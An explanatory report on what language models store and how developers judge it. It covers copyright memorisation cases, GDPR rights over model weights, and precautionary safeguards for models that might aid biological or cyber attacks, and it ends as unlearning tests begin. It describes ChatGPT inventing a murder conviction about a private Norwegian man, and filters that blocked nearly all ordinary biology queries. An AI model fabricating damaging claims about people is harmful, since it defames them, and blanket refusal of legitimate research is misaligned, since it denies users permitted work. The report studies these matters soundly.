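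A week earlier, the English High Court had found no copies in Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images had sued over the use of its pictures in training. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty dropped its main claim because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing article, but only if it contained a copy. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* describes the technical premise that training on the photographs had altered the weights, but that the weights held only learned patterns and features and never the visual information in the pictures.

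The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. In the Munich case, the model had reproduced the lyrics in its output. *Copyright infringement and AI* (Sookman, 2025) reports that in the London case, Getty did not try to show that the weights included a reproduction of any of its works. Getty argued that it didn't have to, because making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done so in the UK. The parties therefore never contested whether Stable Diffusion had memorised particular photographs. The London court's finding is weak evidence about image models in general, and Cooper and colleagues cite earlier research that extracted training images from models of the same type.

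Either ruling could still change. Hogan Lovells lists the Munich case as pending before the city's Higher Regional Court and the London case as under appeal. Tobitt (2025) reports that a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty argues that the law doesn't require an actual copy, so a win would not establish that Stable Diffusion contains its photographs. A win might also have little practical effect. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version brings the weights into the UK, since the web version runs on servers abroad.

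American judges have also noticed missing evidence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, they ruled that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that in neither case did the authors bring compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. Kadrey would have struggled to find any, since coverage of *Sandman Slim* was below 0.4% in every model tested. Another author whose work featured in the same case, Ta-Nehisi Coates, could have pointed to *We Were Eight Years in Power*, large parts of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. Cooper and colleagues argue that such differences make class actions, which require all the authors to share a common complaint, a poor fit for claims about memorisation. (One of them, the law professor Mark Lemley, has represented AI companies in copyright cases.)

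### What a developer can truthfully say

If a novelist asks a developer whether her book is in its model, the developer can truthfully say that the weights contain no file of the book. Hayes and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, make the same point in a footnote, but add that a model has "memorized" a text if prompts can make it generate very close copies. A developer who says only that the model contains "statistical patterns" hasn't told the novelist whether it can generate such copies of her book.

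The developer can say that the model has not memorised a passage if neither the passage nor a close variant was in the training data. This is the strongest denial available, but it depends on a thorough search of that data, and searching for the book's title isn't enough. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, still completed four passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, that were probably elsewhere in its training data.

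If the model did train on the book, the developer can only report what a test found. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an openly released family of models, does this carefully. The developers used a technique that skips some tokens when calculating the loss, so that a model never trains on a passage as an unbroken sequence. They reported no word-for-word memorisation of texts that appeared up to 128 times in training, when tested with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. The claim doesn't cover a sentence that thousands of websites quote, or a paraphrase of a novel's plot.

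The developer cannot truthfully say, based on failed extraction attempts, that the book isn't in the model. A low average extraction rate across all books wouldn't show this either, since Llama 3.1 70B would also have had a low average despite containing *Harry Potter*.

The company could, however, run the test on the novelist's book. It has the weights, so it can calculate p for every passage, which she cannot do from outside. The 2025 study ran more than 3,000 combinations of book, model and settings in 394 days of graphics-processor time, or about three hours each, though a large commercial model would take longer. The novelist could supply an unpublished manuscript as the control, because it is in her own style and, if it has never been online, cannot have been in the training data.

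## What a chatbot has learned about a private person

A novelist can compare a chatbot's output with her book, but a private person who asks a chatbot about himself can only check whether each statement is true. He can't tell whether the model stored the information, inferred it from his name or made it up.

### Completing sentences about a name

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) introduces LMP2, a tool that lets people test what a model connects with their name. A user enters his full name, picks three of 50 details, such as eye colour or occupation, and fills in the true answers. The software then writes sentences about him that break off two letters into the last word, and the model completes them. For example, it might complete "Harry Potter lives in Ho" with "Hogwarts". Some of the two-letter fragments come from the true answers and 20 are random,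 and the software tries each in up to five wordings. It ranks the completions by how often they appear and the probability the model assigns them, and reports high confidence when one completion dominates.

To allow for what the model would write about anyone, the software also replaces the name with "this person" and subtracts the result. For models that reveal their probabilities, the idea is

association = log₂ P(answer, given the name) − log₂ P(answer, given "this person")

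If the model gives "brown" eyes a probability of 60% for both "this person" and Jane Doe, the association is zero. But if it gives "female" a probability of 50% for "this person" and 99% for Jane Doe, the association is about one bit, even though the model would write "female" for any Jane.

The researchers therefore tested how much of a model's output about a person can come from the name alone. They combined common first names and surnames into 100 names of people who don't exist, and compared these with 100 famous people on eight models, five commercial (including GPT-5 and Grok-3) and three small open-weight. Confidence was higher for the famous people, and in most models the difference was clear. But confident answers were often wrong. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

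### What GPT-4o got right

Staufer and Morehouse then had 303 residents of 19 EU countries try the tool on themselves, using only GPT-4o, to save money. Participants judged 45% of its top answers correct. The table gives results for some of the details that at least 20 people chose.

| Detail | People who chose it | Top answer right (%) | Seen or put online (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94 | 87 |
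| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84 | 44 |
| Native language | 56 | 77 | 66 |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72 | 33 |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38 | 33 |
| Residence | 24 | 29 | 58 |
| Occupation | 30 | 7 | 83 |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4 | 49 |
| Height | 47 | 0 | 19 |

According to the paper's summary, GPT-4o produced 11 details with at least 60% accuracy. One was the number of people the participant had killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight people who asked, presumably by answering zero. The accuracy figure for another, awards received, is based on three people.

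The tool also gave the model a hint, because some of the fragments came from the true answer. Few eye colours begin with "bl", so a model that has to complete "bl" will probably write "blue", whatever it has learned about the person. Subtracting the result for "this person" should partly offset this, but the ranking gives more weight to how often a completion appears. Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o wasn't just guessing the most common trait, because it also did well on less common ones such as blue eyes, but the hint could explain that too. The hint would help much less with occupations, since many of them share their first two letters with others.

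Birth dates are better evidence of stored facts, because a name gives almost no clue to a full date, even with two of the date's digits supplied. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave birth dates for famous people, at least 83% were right, but GPT-4o gave the right date for only two participants.

For ordinary people, GPT-4o seems to have inferred much of what it got right from the name itself. It was right 50% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% of the time for those who thought it didn't. It did no better on people with rare names, though a rare name should make it easier to link a person to documents about them. GPT-4o was also right about 61% of the details that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32% of the others. Staufer and Morehouse take this as a sign that GPT-4o wasn't only inferring. But the two groups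 contain different kinds of detail, and some that are usually online, such as a person's sex, are also easy to guess from a first name. Of the 30 people who chose occupation, 25 had seen or put it online, but GPT-4o got only two right.

Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their tool can't show whether a correct answer about a person came from documents about him or from patterns across many people. They argue that this makes little difference to him, since the model attaches the claim to his name either way.

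Participants called only 4% of the answers a privacy violation, and their most common reaction was "neutral". Yet 72% said they would want models to erase or correct personal data about them. These mild reactions may reflect what participants chose to check. In a separate survey of 155 people, respondents worried most about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of the 303 participants checked their phone number or a medical condition.

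### Stored, inferred or invented

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the man whose divorce the local paper reported that he is divorced. The model may have stored the newspaper report. It may have inferred the divorce from details in his question, such as his age and a mention of living alone. Or it may have been writing a short biography and added a divorce because biographies often include one. The statement's being true doesn't reveal which of these happened. A false statement wouldn't reveal its source either, because the model may have stored a mistake the newspaper made.

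He could ask the question again in other words. Invented answers tend to vary more than stored facts, but a strong inference can be just as consistent. He could also ask the same question about a made-up name. If the chatbot says the made-up man is divorced too, its answer about the real man probably doesn't depend on anything the model has stored about him. A different answer could still arise because the two names suggest different ages or countries. If the chatbot has web search, it may also have just found the article online, without the model ever having stored it.

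One answer can also mix these sources. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a court reporter whom ChatGPT confused with the cases he covered and described as a criminal. The model had apparently learned a real connection between his name and the crimes, but got the relationship wrong.

The same article is mainly about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role who asked ChatGPT who he was. In a complaint to Norway's data protection authority, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb (2025) says ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, but the answer was right that he has three sons and that his home town is Trondheim. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that he also found the age gap between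 the boys roughly right, and took this as a sign that ChatGPT had some accurate information about him.

He may be correct, but the complaint doesn't identify a document from which the model could have learned these details, and coincidence is hard to rule out. Suppose a model given only his name had a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the right Norwegian city, a 1 in 5 chance of choosing three children and a 1 in 8 chance of making them all boys. It would get all three right for one person in 800. Many people have asked ChatGPT about themselves, and those whose false biographies contained no true details had less reason to complain.

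OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. The chatbot can now search the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer. But noyb believes the false information remains in the system, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*. Nobody has shown that the information was ever stored there. The model may have made up the story only when Holmen asked, in which case its weights made such an answer possible without storing the story.

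### Whether a model holds personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It gives people the right to see their data, have it corrected and, in some circumstances, have it erased. These rights extend to a model's weights only if the weights hold personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about whether they do.

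*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, argues that language models store no personal data. A typical model splits the name "Mia Müller" into four tokens, "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights capture only how these fragments relate. No fragment identifies a particular person, as a library card number would. On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. It would also be legal for a company to use a model whose developer broke the law in training it.

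The argument about tokens would also imply that a text file can't contain a person's name. A text file stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers, one for each character, and it contains her name even though no single number refers to her. The test should be whether the information can be recovered from the numbers together. A Munich court later found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, though it was applying copyright law.

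Hamburg's other argument relies on EU case law, under which information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The Commissioner considers that extracting training data takes expertise, money and access to the original data for comparison, and that it may be illegal in Germany. This argument is reasonable for a stranger hunting for phone numbers, but weaker for a man asking about himself, because he already has the facts to compare and only has to type his name.

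Another German authority, in Baden-Württemberg, took a different view. In October 2024 it said that numbers which encode data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position in between. It treats the prompt as what identifies the person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts people are likely to use in a given application.

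### The Board's test

Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position. The Board brings together the national authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, rejects Hamburg's general answer. It says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model designed to supply personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are "insignificant" for every person in that data:

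1. the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may therefore demand more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can access.

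The developer has to supply the evidence. The Board suggests that authorities look at how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. They should also look at who tested the model, when and how, and whether the testers checked if it repeats training data or reveals whose data it trained on. The Board also lists the ratio of training data to parameters, which limits how much a model can store about the average person. However, the test applies to every person.

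The Board acknowledges that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the kind of attack tested, and it sets no figure for "insignificant". If an authority can't confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer that doesn't know what its model has learned therefore can't simply call it anonymous. Companies that use someone else's model also have to consider whether the developer trained it lawfully, unless the model is anonymous.

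### Developments up to December 2026

Authorities are still working on the question. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) invited comments until August 2025 in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, which builds on the Board's opinion. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reviewed five years of its own work in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026. The review has sections on transparency and the right to object, but no separate section on access or erasure.

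Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published in October 2026, that the Irish authority now also has Holmen's complaint. Jansen argues that an invented statement counts as personal data if it appears factual rather than fictional. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen would count by that standard, since it gave a date, a place and a prison sentence.

An Irish ruling suggests that a decision on Holmen's complaint could affect people other than him, although the ruling was about a data warehouse, not an AI model. The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026) describes a dispute that began when one Facebook user said that Meta had not given him all his data. The High Court ruled in May that the authority may respond to a single complaint with orders that affect all of a company's users.

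The law may change. Ireland held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council in the second half of 2026, and the campaign group noyb says that a leaked Irish proposal would put AI companies' interest in profit ahead of people's fundamental rights. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models.

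### Rights without an inventory

Even if the law gives people rights over the weights, developers will find those rights hard to honour. A company that receives a request for access can search its customer records for a name, but it can't search weights that way. A search of the training data may turn up other people with the same name, and the model may have retained nothing from the documents found. The company could question the model instead, but the answers would mix facts with inferences and might include new falsehoods about the person.

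Correcting what a model has learned about a person is also hard. If the model has stored a wrong birth date, there is no single entry to change. If it has stored no date and is guessing, the developer would have to train it either to decline to answer or to give the right date, which would add personal data to the model. To erase a fact, a developer can remove documents that contain it before training the next model, but it is hard to check whether a fact has been erased from an existing model.

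ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date for the birthday of Max Schrems, the founder of noyb. TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'* reports that, according to noyb, OpenAI said it was impossible to correct or erase the data and didn't respond adequately to his request for access. OpenAI said it could only block the information on certain prompts, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*.

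An output filter of this kind can stop a harmful statement quickly, but it doesn't change the weights. A filter that looks for a name may also block true information and answers about other people with that name, and miss descriptions that don't use it. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Under the Board's test, a filter can make users less likely to obtain personal data through queries, but it doesn't make someone with the weights less likely to extract it. Some chatbots let users delete memories saved from their conversations, but Staufer and Morehouse point out that this doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

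They propose that a person's rights should depend on the type of answer. People would have a right of access to information that they or others had supplied, but not to a model's inferences. They could ask a company to correct or erase consistent inferences too, within limits, but would have no rights over inconsistent guesses. To apply these rules, a company would have to distinguish stored facts from inferences, which the researchers' own tool can't do. The rules might also leave Holmen with no rights over ChatGPT's accusation of murder. His complaint describes a single conversation, and if ChatGPT gave a different answer each time, the accusation would count as a guess.

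A data protection lawyer whom the researchers consulted said that people who want to file a request should be able to show which version of the model gave the answer, when, in response to which prompt, and how reliably it repeats that answer.

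## Releasing a model when dangerous knowledge cannot be ruled out

A developer can't list what its model has learned about weapons, just as it can't say what the model has stored about one person, but it still has to decide whether to release the model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for them.

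Anthropic was applying its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it writes for itself. The policy sets thresholds for certain dangerous abilities. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using one. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must move from its baseline protections, called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), to ASL-3 if a model reaches this threshold. It must also do so if it has not yet determined that the model is far enough below the threshold, so an inconclusive test has the same effect as a positive one.

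Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic says testing takes longer as models approach a threshold, and it released Opus 4 before testing was finished. It left open a return to ASL-2 if the results showed the model was far enough below the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic says "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

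Under ASL-3, separate language models called classifiers read what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of content, which at first covered only biological weapons. They target long, repeated help with a weapon rather than single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security measures protect the weights, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so copying files as large as the weights would take a long time. Unlike filtering dangerous material out of the training data, these safeguards do not change what the model has learned.

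### What the tests could show

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 gave mixed results. The model's system card, a report on its testing, describes 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic would have considered the threshold reached if the model had matched or beaten experts on 27 of them. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic considers the human grading unreliable. Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both beat the expert average of 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images, so that test could no longer help rule out dangerous knowledge in either model. Opus 4 reached human level on three of four sets of questions about laboratory skills and fell well short on the fourth, which was about reading figures. Longer virology tasks raised Anthropic's concern most clearly. On one, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.55.

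Experts also questioned the model at length. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes their finding of "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, along with critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Finally, Anthropic ran a small trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, though a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. The institute found no such trial at six other developers.

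In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had got from such tests to its decision. The results above show that Anthropic had no tests left that could rule out the danger, not that Opus 4 was dangerous. Under Anthropic's rule, that was enough. An advantage of the rule is that weak tests lead to stricter safeguards, provided that the developer admits the tests are weak.

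Some tests also measured the wrong thing. Anthropic found that models could score very highly on a set of computational biology tasks meant to test analysis by recalling published results or looking them up. OpenAI later got round this problem with a test described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had run but not published, so the answers should not be in its training data.

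### The same decision at later releases

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which High is the level just below the top one, Critical. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as High anyway. The table lists this and later decisions.

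| Date | Model | Ability | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping people with basic training to acquire CBRN weapons | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Helping a novice to cause severe biological harm | No definitive evidence, but treated as present |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, thinking version | Helping a novice to cause severe biological harm | No definitive evidence, but treated as present |
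| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Attacking well-protected computer systems unaided | Not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Attacking well-protected computer systems unaided | Present |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Treated as present |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Standing in for rare experts in developing new ones (CB-2) | Absent |

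Astra is the only model for which a developer moved from doubt to a positive finding. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the better evidence the company had by 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke into a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

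OpenAI settled that question in 25 days, but Anthropic was still unsure about biology 16 months after releasing Opus 4. In its summary for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic (2026) writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold for significant help with known weapons. A working attack on a test computer demonstrates the dangerous ability itself. Biology is probably harder to settle because nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Biologists have to test separate steps or harmless substitutes instead.

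Without a conclusive test, developers tend to give a new model the same precautionary rating as earlier ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because it is broadly as capable as earlier models with that rating. In October 2026, Anthropic gave the same rating to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, using only automated tests. It relied more on human judgement to find that Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2. Expert testers reported that the model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts.

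### Knowledge, willingness and help

These ratings combine three things that can vary separately: what a model has learned, what it will output, and how much its answers help a particular person.

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, shows how much a model's willingness to answer can change while its knowledge stays the same. OpenAI released it on 30 October 2026 to approved organisations only, with a High rating in biology and chemistry. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Astra got 63.3% right and GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3%, based on each model's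 most frequent answer in 32 attempts. Because the two models have the same weights, the 15-point gap is not evidence that either has learned more than the other.

Refusals can hide knowledge in this test, as they did in Li's quiz, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85.0% this way, above the 80% threshold that indicates High capability, but it falls below the threshold if refusals count as wrong. OpenAI uses the higher score, applying the same precaution to marking the test that Anthropic's rule applies to releasing a model.

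A model's refusals can also change after release. The biosecurity group SecureBio regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A system card describes a model's refusals at launch, so it can soon be out of date.

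A correct answer may not help a user who can't recognise it as correct. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 on questions about unusual biology, its average score was 0.45. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic considers the average more realistic, because someone planning harm could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 also noticed that users without expertise in a subject missed the model's scientific errors.

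### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on practical help comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without safety classifiers, which removed at least one obstacle to getting answers.

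Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers provided a laboratory and materials but no instructions beyond safety training. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without LLMs (6.6%).

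Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would succeed. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

They therefore fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks after the trial. It estimates that LLMs made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete a task using the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with an LLM, but the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. The model gives an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all.

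Other results suggest some benefit from using LLMs. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the LLM group than in the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used LLMs more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

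The novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Recent stories*, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

That finding is one reason the trial settles little about the models of 2026. If novices failed partly because the advice was wrong, a model that makes fewer mistakes could help them more. Most of the models in the trial dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in its last weeks. People have also had more practice with LLMs since then, and developers have connected models to specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result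 as a worst-case estimate. In some respects, though, the trial was easier than reality, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. (One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, a body that brings together major AI developers. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

### Why act before the evidence is in

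The argument for precaution compares the costs of two mistakes. A developer may restrict a harmless model, or it may leave a dangerous one unrestricted. Safeguards are worth having if

p × H × r > C

Here p is the probability that the model can give dangerous help, H is the expected harm if it can and has no safeguards, r is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is the loss the safeguards cause, mainly to legitimate users. Suppose H is 1,000 times C and the safeguards would prevent half the harm. They are then worthwhile for any p above 0.2%, so the developer can justify them without showing that the model is probably dangerous. The argument's weakness is that nobody has reliable figures for p or H, and a large enough guess at H would justify blocking almost anything.

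Timing strengthens the case, because a developer can loosen a filter later but can't take back advice its model has already given. Anthropic also wanted to find the faults in its ASL-3 safeguards before it depended on them. And some users may already be looking for this kind of help. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support" the development of biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own account, and "could support" is much weaker than a finding that anyone was making a weapon.

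### What precaution costs

Precautions inconvenience legitimate users even if the danger turns out not to exist. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with "almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocked questions, including harmless ones about laboratory results and symptoms, went to a less capable model. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

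Anthropic replies that the realistic alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filter. In August 2026 it introduced a more precise filter, which sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model in Anthropic's own tests. But the new filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The precaution most restricts the people who could do the most good with the model, and a better filter may not help them, because medical research and weapons research can involve the same steps. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

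Both companies therefore check who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some classifiers, and OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 to laboratories that can show a legitimate purpose and control who uses it. This eases the restrictions on established institutions, but probably does less for a student or an independent researcher.

### The developer as judge

The company that decides whether a model has reached a threshold also wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests and earns money from the release. Outsiders can check little of this. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's system card, calls a claim to have met the company's High security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind the decision was breaking down.

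A company's finding is more credible when it goes against the company's interests. A company that says it can't rule out dangerous knowledge has to spend money and annoy customers, so that finding is fairly credible. Finding that the model has not reached CB-2 spares the company some of that, so an outside check is worth more. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines such a finding. It recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, about three models earlier.

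Developers can answer that outsiders already help test models. SecureBio and Deloitte supplied some of the tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, one of the lab's two aims is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, but OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so the lab may depend heavily on companies whose models it examines.

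### Thresholds that move

A developer can also change the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

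The wording of CB-2 has changed too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record, the threshold used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. In the version that accompanied Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, a model had to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon to meet it. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds considerably harder to reach.

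The change may have mattered within weeks. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, says that the underlying model does not cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also says that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced people who intend harm. That sounds close to the older wording reported by ConductAtlas.

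There are good reasons to revise a threshold. Anthropic wrote the early ones before anyone had tested models this capable, and a vague definition lets a company reach whatever finding it likes. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on an earlier system card, the February 2026 version of the policy also relies less on a yes-or-no threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. That suits evidence that is rarely conclusive, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

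Anthropic can also point out that it did not wait for CB-2 before giving Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 broader biology filters than CB-1 alone would have required. It kept the narrower filters for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it judged much less capable of helping to develop new weapons. A company could make such changes more credible by publishing each revision before testing the next model and reporting how that model would have fared under the old wording.

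## Checking whether knowledge has been removed from a model

A developer that can't rule out dangerous knowledge in a finished model can try to remove the knowledge, or train a new model without it. *Unlearning* changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer shows what it learned about a subject. *Filtering* deletes documents on the subject from the data before training. Both can produce a model that fails questions on the subject. But a model can encode facts it doesn't recall, so wrong answers alone don't show that the knowledge is absent.

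### Retraining on some of the facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter test. They start from a definition of removal. Suppose the fact is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer and W the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact only if

I(W; Y) = 0

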